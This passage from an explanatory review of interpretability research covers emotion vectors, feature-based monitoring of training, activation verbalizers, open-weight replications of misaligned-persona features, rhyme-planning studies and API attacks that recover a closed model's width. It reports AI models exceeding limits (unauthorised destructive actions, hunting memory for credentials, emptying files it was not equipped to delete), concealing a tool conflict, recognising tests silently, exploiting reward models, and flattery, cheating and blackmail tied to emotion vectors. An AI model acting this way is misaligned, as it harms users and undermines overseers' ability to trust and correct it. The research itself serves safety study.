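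The study is more informative about training. Lindsey also tested unreleased helpful-only variants, which share the production models' base models but went through different post-training. Some of these variants often reported injections that had not happened, as did the base models. No base model identified injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms. Post-training evidently matters a great deal for detecting injections accurately, though the study can't show which part of it is responsible.

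### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, examined how Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions and whether these representations affect what it does. The study appeared six months after the model's release, but Anthropic used its method to assess a newer model in the same month the study was published.

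Researchers had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, about 205,000 in total. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text. Most of the published results use the vectors from one layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

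The emotion vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, researchers wrote a message in which a user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol, and varied only the dose. The vectors' activation changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

They then gave Sonnet 4.5 pairs of activities, drawn from a list of 64, and asked which it preferred. They used the answers to compute an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

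Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would then choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

These interventions were strong, adding vectors half as long as a typical activation at each of several middle layers. On their own, they would show only that the vectors can change preferences. Better evidence comes from a comparison across 35 emotions, in which the effect of steering closely followed the correlation measured without steering (r = 0.85). Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors influence how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks or resorts to blackmail. They stress that these results do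 not imply that the model feels anything.

Sonnet 4.5's stated preferences depend partly on representations of human emotions, and users could not discover this from its answers. Sofroniew and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 learned these representations in pre-training, because predicting what people will say or do requires some model of how they feel.

### Reckless actions by Claude Mythos Preview

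Anthropic used emotion vectors and several other methods to assess Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided in April 2026 to offer only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The system card describes an autoencoder trained about two thirds of the way through a post-training snapshot, but its account of the method doesn't give the autoencoder's size or error.

Anthropic first used the features to monitor reinforcement learning. The researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, and periodically sampled transcripts from training. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. This threshold flags some harmless transcripts by design, so Claude sorted the results into groups and people read the most worrying ones. The card gives three examples "out of many more", but not the number of transcripts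 flagged or how many of those contained real problems.

In one training episode, Mythos Preview had to delete some files, but a bug in the setup left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. As it considered doing this, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions in general. The researchers sometimes fixed problems they found this way, but they did not train the model on the feature activations.

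Researchers also investigated why earlier versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions that users had not authorised. They truncated real coding sessions by Anthropic staff just before such an action and had the model continue. Steering towards calm emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or character traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow higher activation of the positive emotions.

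One steering result makes it harder to infer a model's intentions from a feature's label. In one session, the model searched another program's memory for login credentials. Strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code made this less likely because the model stopped and refused. Weakening it did too, because the model tried ordinary methods without ever considering the search. In other sessions, moderate strengthening made misbehaviour more common, while strong steering made it rarer. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it.

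The card also compares Mythos Preview with its base model. Emotion vectors were about equally active in both, but vectors for rigorous characters were more active in the final model. Some reckless behaviours became more common during post-training, and many were already present in the base model. The researchers struggled to trace the changes to any general mechanism.

### Translating activations into text

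The Mythos Preview card also uses a tool that describes an activation in ordinary English, but leaves the tool's training procedure to later work. A month later, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) described the method and its use on Claude Opus 4.6.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start out as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z and tries to recover h. Training rewards the pair for a small error:

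‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

This formula does not require z to make sense to a person. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. The researchers therefore first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and kept the verbalizer from drifting too far during the main training.

The finished systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance at a layer two thirds of the way through Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65%, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because the new method first scales every activation to the same length.

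The explanations helped uncover a fault in Opus 4.6's training data. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the explanations referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples in the data.

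In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The explanations referred to deception only at the answer itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

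They also used the method to check whether the model recognized tests without saying so. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and counted the transcript if the explanation for any of them referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed recognition by this measure. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. According to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% on real conversations.

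The absolute rates mean little because the measure can be too high or too low. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, a transcript with 50 explanations would have a 4.9% chance of being wrongly counted. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the measure flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly said it was being tested, apparently because the 50 tokens missed the relevant sentences. Comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy. The rate fell when the researchers steered the model against recognizing tests, and it generally fell or stayed the same when they made prompts more realistic.

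A verbalizer is a language model, so it can make things up or infer more than the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalizers made many false statements about the text the model under study was reading. Statements about general themes were more reliable than those about specific details, and true statements were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check such statements against the text, but they have no equivalent check for statements about what the model believes.

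The choice of layer also affects what a verbalizer reports. The researchers studied the variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit biases in reward models. A verbalizer trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint described this motive, while one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Several of the newer studies rely mainly on a single layer at about two thirds, so they could miss similar representations.

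Like the circuit-tracing paper, this one reports training compute only for an open-weight model. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the main training took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

### More about training, no more about structure

The table compares what the five newer documents disclose in their accounts of methods with what the two 2024 papers on production models disclosed.

| Document | Layer studied | Dictionary size | Reconstruction quality | Depth, width or parameter count |
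|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet paper, 2024 | halfway | three exact sizes | at least 65% of variance | not given |
| GPT-4 paper, 2024 | five sixths | 16 million | plots and a fitted law | not given |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 card | "the middle layer" | not given | "stable", no figure | not given |
| Lindsey, nine Claude models | about two thirds; slightly over half | no dictionary | does not apply | not given |
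| Sofroniew and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 | about two thirds | no dictionary | does not apply | not given |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card | about two thirds | not given | not given | not given |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, three Claude models | two thirds | no dictionary for the text method | 60–80% of variance | not given |

On architecture, nothing has changed. All seven documents locate a layer in relative terms, and none gives the model's depth, width or parameter count.

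Both 2024 papers give the size of the autoencoder's dictionary and some measure of its error, but neither system card gives a figure for either. This makes the system cards' feature results harder to judge, as the missing error figure did for GPT-4o.

The five newer documents reveal more about training than the two 2024 papers. At least four of them compare snapshots, base models or differently post-trained variants, or report on faulty early versions, while neither 2024 paper compares stages of one model's training.

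In the summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", but gives no rate. The summary of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the same month, makes a bolder claim, that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Anthropic had been more careful about the search for credentials in the Mythos Preview card, where it concluded that the features and text explanations showed some awareness that the actions might be unsafe, but gave no clear evidence that the model knew they were wrong.

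## The same studies repeated on open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma, and record its activations. This lets outside researchers repeat OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments on models whose depth and width are public. If a villain feature or the two-step inference from Dallas to Texas to Austin also appears in these models, it is probably common in language models, so finding it in GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Haiku reveals little that is particular to them.

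A failed repetition is harder to interpret. The open models in these studies have between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. Their training data and feature dictionaries also differ from those of the closed models, and any of these differences could make an effect disappear.

### Misaligned personas in Llama and Qwen

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, repeated part of the GPT-4o persona study on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They did the work during an Anthropic fellowship and stopped when they learned that OpenAI had been doing something similar.

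They fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and measured how its average activation changed at the last token before the reply. They compared this change with the 131,072 directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and examined the 200 that matched it best. OpenAI had used a dictionary with 16 times as many directions, trained on more than 200 times as many tokens.

One feature in Llama's layer 11 fires on jailbreak prompts that ask for an evil version of "DAN". When Arditi and Chen steered Llama with this feature and offered it a wish, its answer was a nuclear meltdown. Another feature responds to opposites, including "AntiGPT" prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini had used both names for itself in its written reasoning. Arditi and Chen also found features in Qwen's layer 15 for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains. Removing ten selected features from one layer of each model made misaligned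 answers much rarer, though some remained.

The choice of features was fairly stable. When Arditi and Chen fine-tuned each model with three random seeds, 145 of Llama's top 200 features and 158 of Qwen's appeared every time. But many of the misalignment features also became stronger, though to a lesser extent, after training on good medical advice, so a rise in such a feature is not enough to identify a misaligned model.

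The open-weight replication used activations from post-trained models, so unlike OpenAI's study, it can't show that the features formed during pre-training. In a preliminary comparison, autoencoders trained only on pre-training text found fewer misalignment features than those whose training data included chats. OpenAI found such features using pre-training text alone, perhaps because its autoencoder had a much larger dictionary.

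### From persona features to web pages

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, extends the comparison to four models. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and another on sound advice about the same subject. They then compared the two copies, which rules out changes that any training on, say, medical questions would cause.

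| Model | Layers | Main layer studied | Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning | Features that caused misalignment, of those tested | Misaligned answers with the strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 11 | 23–27% | 4 of 33 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 15 | 21–27% | 5 of 25 | 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 20 | 17–28% | 7 of 39 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 31 | 25–35% | 9 of 29 | 62% |

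These percentages come from 240 answers to eight questions, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's scores on 44 questions, though the pattern is. In all four models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. The strongest feature in Gemma 3 responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, much like GPT-4o's toxic persona feature. Again, the size of a feature's change didn't predict the effect of steering with it.

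For three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 random features from the same lists of most-changed features. These caused misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the features chosen by meaning. Strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers in the medically fine-tuned Llama from 23% to under 2%, which agrees with OpenAI's finding about assistant features. The overlap with Arditi and Chen's features is less informative, because both groups used the same autoencoders for Llama and Qwen.

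Vetter and colleagues then looked for the kind of text that might have produced 23 of the features. The developers haven't published their pre-training data, so the researchers substituted a million web pages from an open collection and ranked them by each feature's average activation. The top pages included profiles of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces. The rankings show what the features respond to, but not whether these or similar pages created them.

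To test whether such pages could cause misalignment, the researchers turned them into pairs of prompts and answers and fine-tuned three of the models on them. When they kept the human author's wording, apart from some cleanup, no model gave more than 5% misaligned answers, and many answers were incoherent. OpenAI had also seen garbled answers after training on human-written text. When GPT-4o mini wrote new answers based on the same pages, the misalignment rate rose to about 10%, with few incoherent answers. Answers based on random pages produced about 4% in the comparable run on Gemma 3. The content of the pages therefore matters, but so does either the answer format or the machine-written style.

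So models from four developers respond to narrow harmful training by strengthening similar characters. The GPT-4o study is still useful evidence about how that model behaves, but its central finding also holds for a model small enough to fit on one graphics card.

### Haiku's circuits in smaller models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for drawing attribution graphs of open models, and a website, Neuronpedia, where people can explore the graphs without writing code. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the library, which works on models of up to 14 billion parameters. They use it to repeat two of the Haiku experiments on Gemma 2 2B.

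When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of 44%, and the graph contained features for Texas. The researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original strength. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%, while "Austin" fell to 9%. These strengths are far above normal, as they were in some of the Haiku experiments.

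The second experiment used a Spanish sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays. Gemma had separate features for basketball and for Spanish, and when the researchers suppressed the Spanish ones, it continued the sentence in English. Two-step recall and the separation of meaning from language evidently don't require a model of Haiku's size, which isn't publicly known.

In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath published a review of such work, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, with researchers from five organisations. It reports that several groups had reimplemented the method and reproduced many of the Haiku findings, but that the behaviours and mechanisms found in small models were often less "exciting". Many graphs had too many error nodes for anyone to trace the important circuits.

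Some experiments on Haiku can't yet be repeated on open models because those models are not good enough at the task. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of Haiku working backwards from a user's suggested answer. The Qwen-3 models in that study, which have up to 14 billion parameters, struggle with such tasks.

### The missing rhyme plan

The hardest finding to reproduce has been that Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line. Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if it represents a later word in a way that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and this representation also influences the words leading up to that word (backward planning).

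The first test used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many errors in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

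Near the end of a couplet's second line, by contrast, the larger Qwen models attended back to the end of the first line and retrieved the sound to rhyme with. Replacing the sound features there changed the rhyme to the new sound in up to about 40% of cases, so the models were planning forward. But the words they wrote before the rhyme suited the new sound no better than the original words had, so there was little sign of backward planning, in which the planned rhyme shapes the words leading up to it.

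Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, which studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activation for one rhyme family from the average for another and added the difference to the activation at a single token at the end of the first line. Models then used the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. The researchers also took second lines the models had written without this intervention, removed the final word, and asked the model to supply it without seeing the first line. Every model chose the right rhyme family more often than chance.

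Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal based on this evidence. But shared subject matter could explain part of the last result. A first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, where "light" is a natural ending even without a plan.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters at the newline between the two lines, where Haiku's plan had appeared. In Gemma 2 2B, steering at the newline made the chosen word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not redirect the rhyme at the end of that line.

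Jacopin then ran a test without a transcoder, in case the transcoder's features were at fault. The test replaced Gemma's entire residual stream at the newline, in every layer, with the one from an almost identical poem whose previous line ended in a different sound. Only 11 of 1,260 lines rhymed with the new sound, compared with 4 without the replacement. In Haiku, inserting a planned word had worked in 70% of poems.

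The three studies are easier to reconcile if small models store the rhyme sound at the last word of the first line and retrieve it later. Changing the sound at that word would then change the rhyme, while changing the newline would not. This is only an inference, since the studies used different models and prompts.

These results don't show that Haiku is unusual for its size. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition rather than a refutation and considers scale a likely explanation. Jacopin describes Haiku as two to three orders of magnitude larger than the models tested, but that figure is an assumption. Hanna and Ameisen call Claude "vastly larger" than Gemma 2 2B, which is some evidence because Ameisen works at Anthropic, but they give no number.

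The dictionaries are another possible cause. Jacopin's transcoders had at most 2.5 million features, while Haiku's had 30 million. In one small Qwen model, injecting one feature raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold, while injecting a different one raised it 33,860-fold. A negative result from one hand-picked feature is therefore weak evidence about a model. Jacopin's replacement test avoids this problem but covers only Gemma 2 2B.

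### How alike the models are

Circuits seem to recur across models and sizes. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits throughout training, not just in the finished model, and reached the conclusion in their title, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. Hanna and Ameisen note that Gemma's circuit for two-step recall looks similar to Claude's. They also found that Qwen's features for Spanish nouns fire on the equivalent English words, which resembles the advantage English has in Haiku.

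Training data can also transfer an effect from one model to another. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 on answers based on the pages that most activated Gemma 3's evil-assistant feature. Gemma 2 then gave misaligned answers up to 11% of the time, slightly more than when the pages were chosen using one of its own features. That suggests the two models associate similar text with similar behaviour, though Google made both.

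Comparisons with closed models are looser. Researchers judge two features similar if they fire on similar text and have similar effects, and nobody outside the companies can compare the activations directly. Two models could meet both criteria and still have quite different internal arrangements of concepts.

Using the same method on both models can also make them look more alike than they are. The joint review gives addition as an example. Other research suggests that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. Transcoders can split a continuous shape into separate features like these, so repeating the Haiku addition study with another transcoder might reproduce the distortion along with the finding.

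Researchers can check circuit tracing on a circuit they already know from other methods. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested it on GPT-2's circuit for deciding whether one number is greater than another. The company considers the test a success for cross-layer transcoders, but also saw hints that they break the computation down differently.

### Gemma Scope

Much of this work depends on dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained and released. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides autoencoders for Gemma 2 and transcoders for its 2-billion-parameter version. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes autoencoders trained on every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream, and transcoders trained on every layer's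 MLP. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this coverage as essential for studying behaviour that appears only at scale.

The largest dictionaries in the release have only about a million features, compared with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. Cross-layer transcoders exist only for the two smallest models, because the computing resources needed for a simple implementation grow with the square of the number of layers. Google trained the dictionaries on text like Gemma's pre-training data, but it has not published that data as it has the model's weights.

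For the post-trained models, McDougall and colleagues started from the base models' dictionaries and trained them further on chats. They cite earlier work at the company in which most features carried over. This makes OpenAI's use of a base-model dictionary on the post-trained GPT-4o more plausible.

Readers can look up the dimensions of an open model, but they can also work out its depth from a few numbers in the Gemma Scope 2 paper. The paper gives the numbers of four of the layers studied in each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. For the five models, from smallest to largest, the layers at 50% are 9, 13, 17, 24 and 31. Doubling these numbers gives depths of 18, 26, 34, 48 and 62, and Vetter and colleagues also list 62 layers for the largest model.

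Width is just as easy to recover. Arditi and Chen's dictionary for Llama has 131,072 features, which they describe as 32 times the width of the residual stream, so the width is 4,096. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) states Gemma 2 2B's width directly, beside the layer number in its description of the data. The Claude 3 Sonnet paper gives its dictionary sizes, so a single ratio like the one for Llama would have disclosed Sonnet's width too.

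## Measuring a closed model's width from its public outputs

In March 2024, two research groups showed that outsiders could find a closed model's width without an interpretability study. They used only the probabilities that customers could get through a company's API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to a model and receive the result. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), mostly from Google DeepMind but with one member from OpenAI, measured five OpenAI models with the company's permission in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and measured one OpenAI model in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Providers have since restricted the outputs both groups used, so the results cover only models from early 2024 or before.

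### Why output scores reveal the width

A language model gets its output scores by multiplying its last vector, which has D numbers, by a matrix that stays the same for every text. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. Its matrix then has five rows of two numbers, and three different texts might produce these scores:

| Token | Row of the matrix | Scores for vector (1, 2) | Scores for vector (3, 1) | Scores for vector (2, −1) |
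|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| green | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| blue | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| black | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| white | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |

In the first text, for example, "white" gets 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. The third list of scores is the second minus the first, because the third vector is the second minus the first. Any other vector of two numbers is also a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1), so every list this model can produce is a combination of the first two lists. An outsider who saw only the lists would find two independent ones, however many they collected. Two is the model's width, even though each list has five entries.

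The same argument works at any size. If h is the vector and W the final matrix, the scores are Wh, and at most D of these lists are independent, however many are collected. An outsider can learn the width from this count only if the vocabulary is larger than the width. With two tokens, even a very wide model could produce only two independent lists. Real vocabularies are large enough. Carlini and colleagues put GPT-4's at about 100,000 tokens, while the widest model they tested, LLaMA 65B, has a width of 8,192.

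Researchers knew this limit as the softmax bottleneck long before 2024, and thought of it as a restriction on what a model can express. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) credits the two 2024 papers with showing that it also leaks information through an API.

APIs that return probabilities usually give their logarithms, not the raw scores. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an outsider can't recover that number. Subtracting the average from each list of log probabilities removes its effect, and the resulting lists still span at most D dimensions, where D is the model's width.

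Rounding is a bigger problem, because it makes every list slightly independent of the others. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of lists and how much the lists vary along each. The variation drops sharply after the last real direction, and the remaining variation is rounding error.

### What the count gets wrong

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models, and for five of them its estimate was within one dimension of the true width. For Pythia 1.4B, which is 2,048 wide, the estimate was 2,047. The researchers attribute the missing dimension to the model's normalisation step, which rescales the vector before the final matrix.

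For GPT-2 small, the sixth model, the method gave a width of 757 instead of 768. The researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions, so the method counted the dimensions in use rather than the full width. In general, the number of independent lists of outputs is a minimum for a model's width.

Faulty data cause the opposite error, because each corrupted list is unlikely to be a combination of the others and so can add a direction that the model doesn't have.

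A provider could also falsify the count. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 small look 1,024 wide by adding small random components to its final step, with little effect on its predictions. OpenAI confirmed that all five results for its models were exactly right, so those results don't depend on the count alone.

### The widths of OpenAI's older models

| Model | Width | Cost of measuring the width | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
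|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues published the first three widths because OpenAI had already deprecated those models. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, which were versions of the model behind ChatGPT. Readers can't work out the withheld widths from the rest of the paper's table, because it gives the number of requests only as a loose upper limit. That limit is the same for babbage and babbage-002, even though their widths differ.

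The last column covers the final matrix itself, which the team recovered for ada and babbage and then deleted. They could recover it only up to multiplication by an unknown D × D matrix, because many pairs of matrices and vectors produce identical scores. The paper lists GPT-4 among the models vulnerable to the attack but reports no measurement of it, and GPT-4's width remains unpublished.

### 4,096, 4,608 or neither

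Finlayson and colleagues had not agreed to withhold their result. They collected nearly 6,000 lists from gpt-3.5-turbo (version 0125) in February 2024, and the drop came between 4,600 and 4,650. Their abstract nevertheless gives the width as "about 4096". They reasoned that developers traditionally choose powers of two, and that about 500 corrupted lists would make a 4,096-wide model look 4,600 wide.

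The figure of 4,096 therefore depends on a guess about measurement error. The fact that it is a power of two is only weak support, because OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and GPT-2 small has a width of 768, neither of which is a power of two.

*Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a width of 4,608 instead, giving it about a 50% chance of being right. Both 4,608 (9 × 512) and the number of processing units in Nvidia's A100 chip (108) are multiples of 9, so matrices of this width would divide evenly among the units. This hardware argument is circumstantial, but 4,608 lies within the measured range and doesn't require assuming that any lists were corrupted.

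Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta returned to the subject a year later in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), where they used the measurement rather than the guess and listed 4,650 as an upper limit for gpt-3.5-turbo's width. Treating the figure as an upper limit is the safest reading. The exact width that OpenAI confirmed to the other team doesn't settle the matter, because it is unpublished and belongs to different versions of the model.

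### From width to size

A dense model of standard proportions has roughly 12 × depth × D² weights, where D is its width. That is about 201 million weights per layer at a width of 4,096, and about 255 million at 4,608. With 32 layers, the depth of Llama 2 7B, the total would be about 6.4 or 8.2 billion. With 64 layers it would be twice that, and the depth can't be determined from the output scores.

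Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models with a width of 4,096 have around that many and unusually narrow or wide models often perform worse. They noted that the total could be much higher if the model is a mixture of experts. According to the LessWrong post, the total is likely three or four times the 7 billion, or 21 to 28 billion. Of the figures behind these estimates, only the width comes from OpenAI's model. The depth is inferred from other companies' models, and the number of experts isn't based on any specific evidence.

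### What the outputs say about the inside

The method applies only to the last matrix. Everything before it involves nonlinear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. The method can't determine the number or type of layers, or the data and stages of training.

This method also can't show what any direction in a model's hidden space means. For ada and babbage, it gave only the width. Templeton and colleagues interpreted features in Claude 3 Sonnet but didn't report the model's width.

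Full lists of probabilities contain more information than a model's width. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that they preserve the model's last vector up to an unknown linear transformation. If a sparse dictionary fits a set of vectors, applying the same transformation to its directions makes it fit the transformed vectors. In principle, an outsider with enough lists could therefore train a sparse autoencoder on a closed model's last vector.

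That autoencoder would be a poor substitute for the ones in the companies' studies, which cover earlier and less specialised layers. The outsider also couldn't steer the model to test a feature. Training the autoencoder would take an enormous number of requests: Finlayson and colleagues estimated 800 for each full list from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, even with their fastest method, and OpenAI trained its largest GPT-4 autoencoder on 40 billion tokens.

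A few scores can still reveal something about what a model represents. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that attributes of an input that the question had not asked about could be predicted better than chance with only the 20 highest scores, and with as few as 100 examples. This shows that information about the attribute reaches the output, but not which layer computed it or whether the model used it.

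### How the providers responded

The measurements depended on two API settings. One returned log-probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. The other, called logit bias, let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. By combining the two, customers could get scores for the rest of the vocabulary. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so this attack didn't work on Claude.

A web page by Carlini's team, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. The researchers had the idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies in December. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company added log-probabilities to its chat API on 15 December. After a 90-day disclosure period, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

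OpenAI's changelog doesn't mention the March change, but a user noticed it. In a thread on the company's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, the user reported that logit bias still affected which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities it returned. According to Carlini and colleagues, separating the two settings makes the attack about ten times as expensive but still possible.

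The two groups disagreed about whether providers should do anything about the leak. Carlini's team treated it as a vulnerability, though they saw no immediate practical harm. Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the width wouldn't help a competitor build a better model, and that full outputs let customers check what a provider is serving. They hoped companies would keep this access as a feature.

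Companies have instead reduced access further. OpenAI's *Changelog* for September 2026 states that GPT-6 Astra does not support log-probabilities, and gives no reason. A user's post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that they are not allowed for reasoning models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt asked whether their absence was a bug. The reply said that it was intended and that version 3 models no longer return log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for customers who use OpenAI's software with Claude, lists both settings as ignored.

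These later restrictions may have nothing to do with width, since full probabilities also help competitors train a model on another model's outputs. Outsiders can no longer repeat the 2024 measurement on these models the same way. The mathematics hasn't changed, though. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the standard output layer as a matrix applied to a vector of length D.

### Recognising a model by its outputs

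The same geometry can identify a model. In the example with five tokens, the score for "blue" is always the sum of the scores for "red" and "green". Another model of width two would follow different equations, so one full list of scores is enough to tell them apart. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on saved training stages of the open model Pythia 70M. An output from one stage fitted only that stage, not the ones just before and after it.

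Customers can also use this to learn a little about training. If a model's scores change but the equations still hold, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the equations change completely, the provider has probably retrained all of it.

Anyone who learns the equations can invent scores that satisfy them, so the 2025 paper by Finlayson and colleagues uses a stricter test. Nearly all current models rescale the last vector to a fixed length before the final step, which the example above left out. With a width of two, the rescaled vectors lie on a circle, and the final matrix stretches the circle into an ellipse. In real models, the ellipse is in D dimensions. In a test with four open-weight models, an output's distance to the ellipse of the model that produced it was several orders of magnitude smaller than its distance to any other model's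 ellipse.

Finding a closed model's ellipse from outside is much harder than finding its width, because the number of lists needed grows with D². At September 2025 prices, the researchers estimated that it would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model 8,192 wide, priced like GPT-4 Turbo, they estimated more than $16 million, and they extrapolated that the computation for a typical model of that size would take thousands of years. They suggest that an owner could give the ellipse to a trusted third party, who could settle disputes over whether the model had produced a given output, provided that log-probabilities were available.

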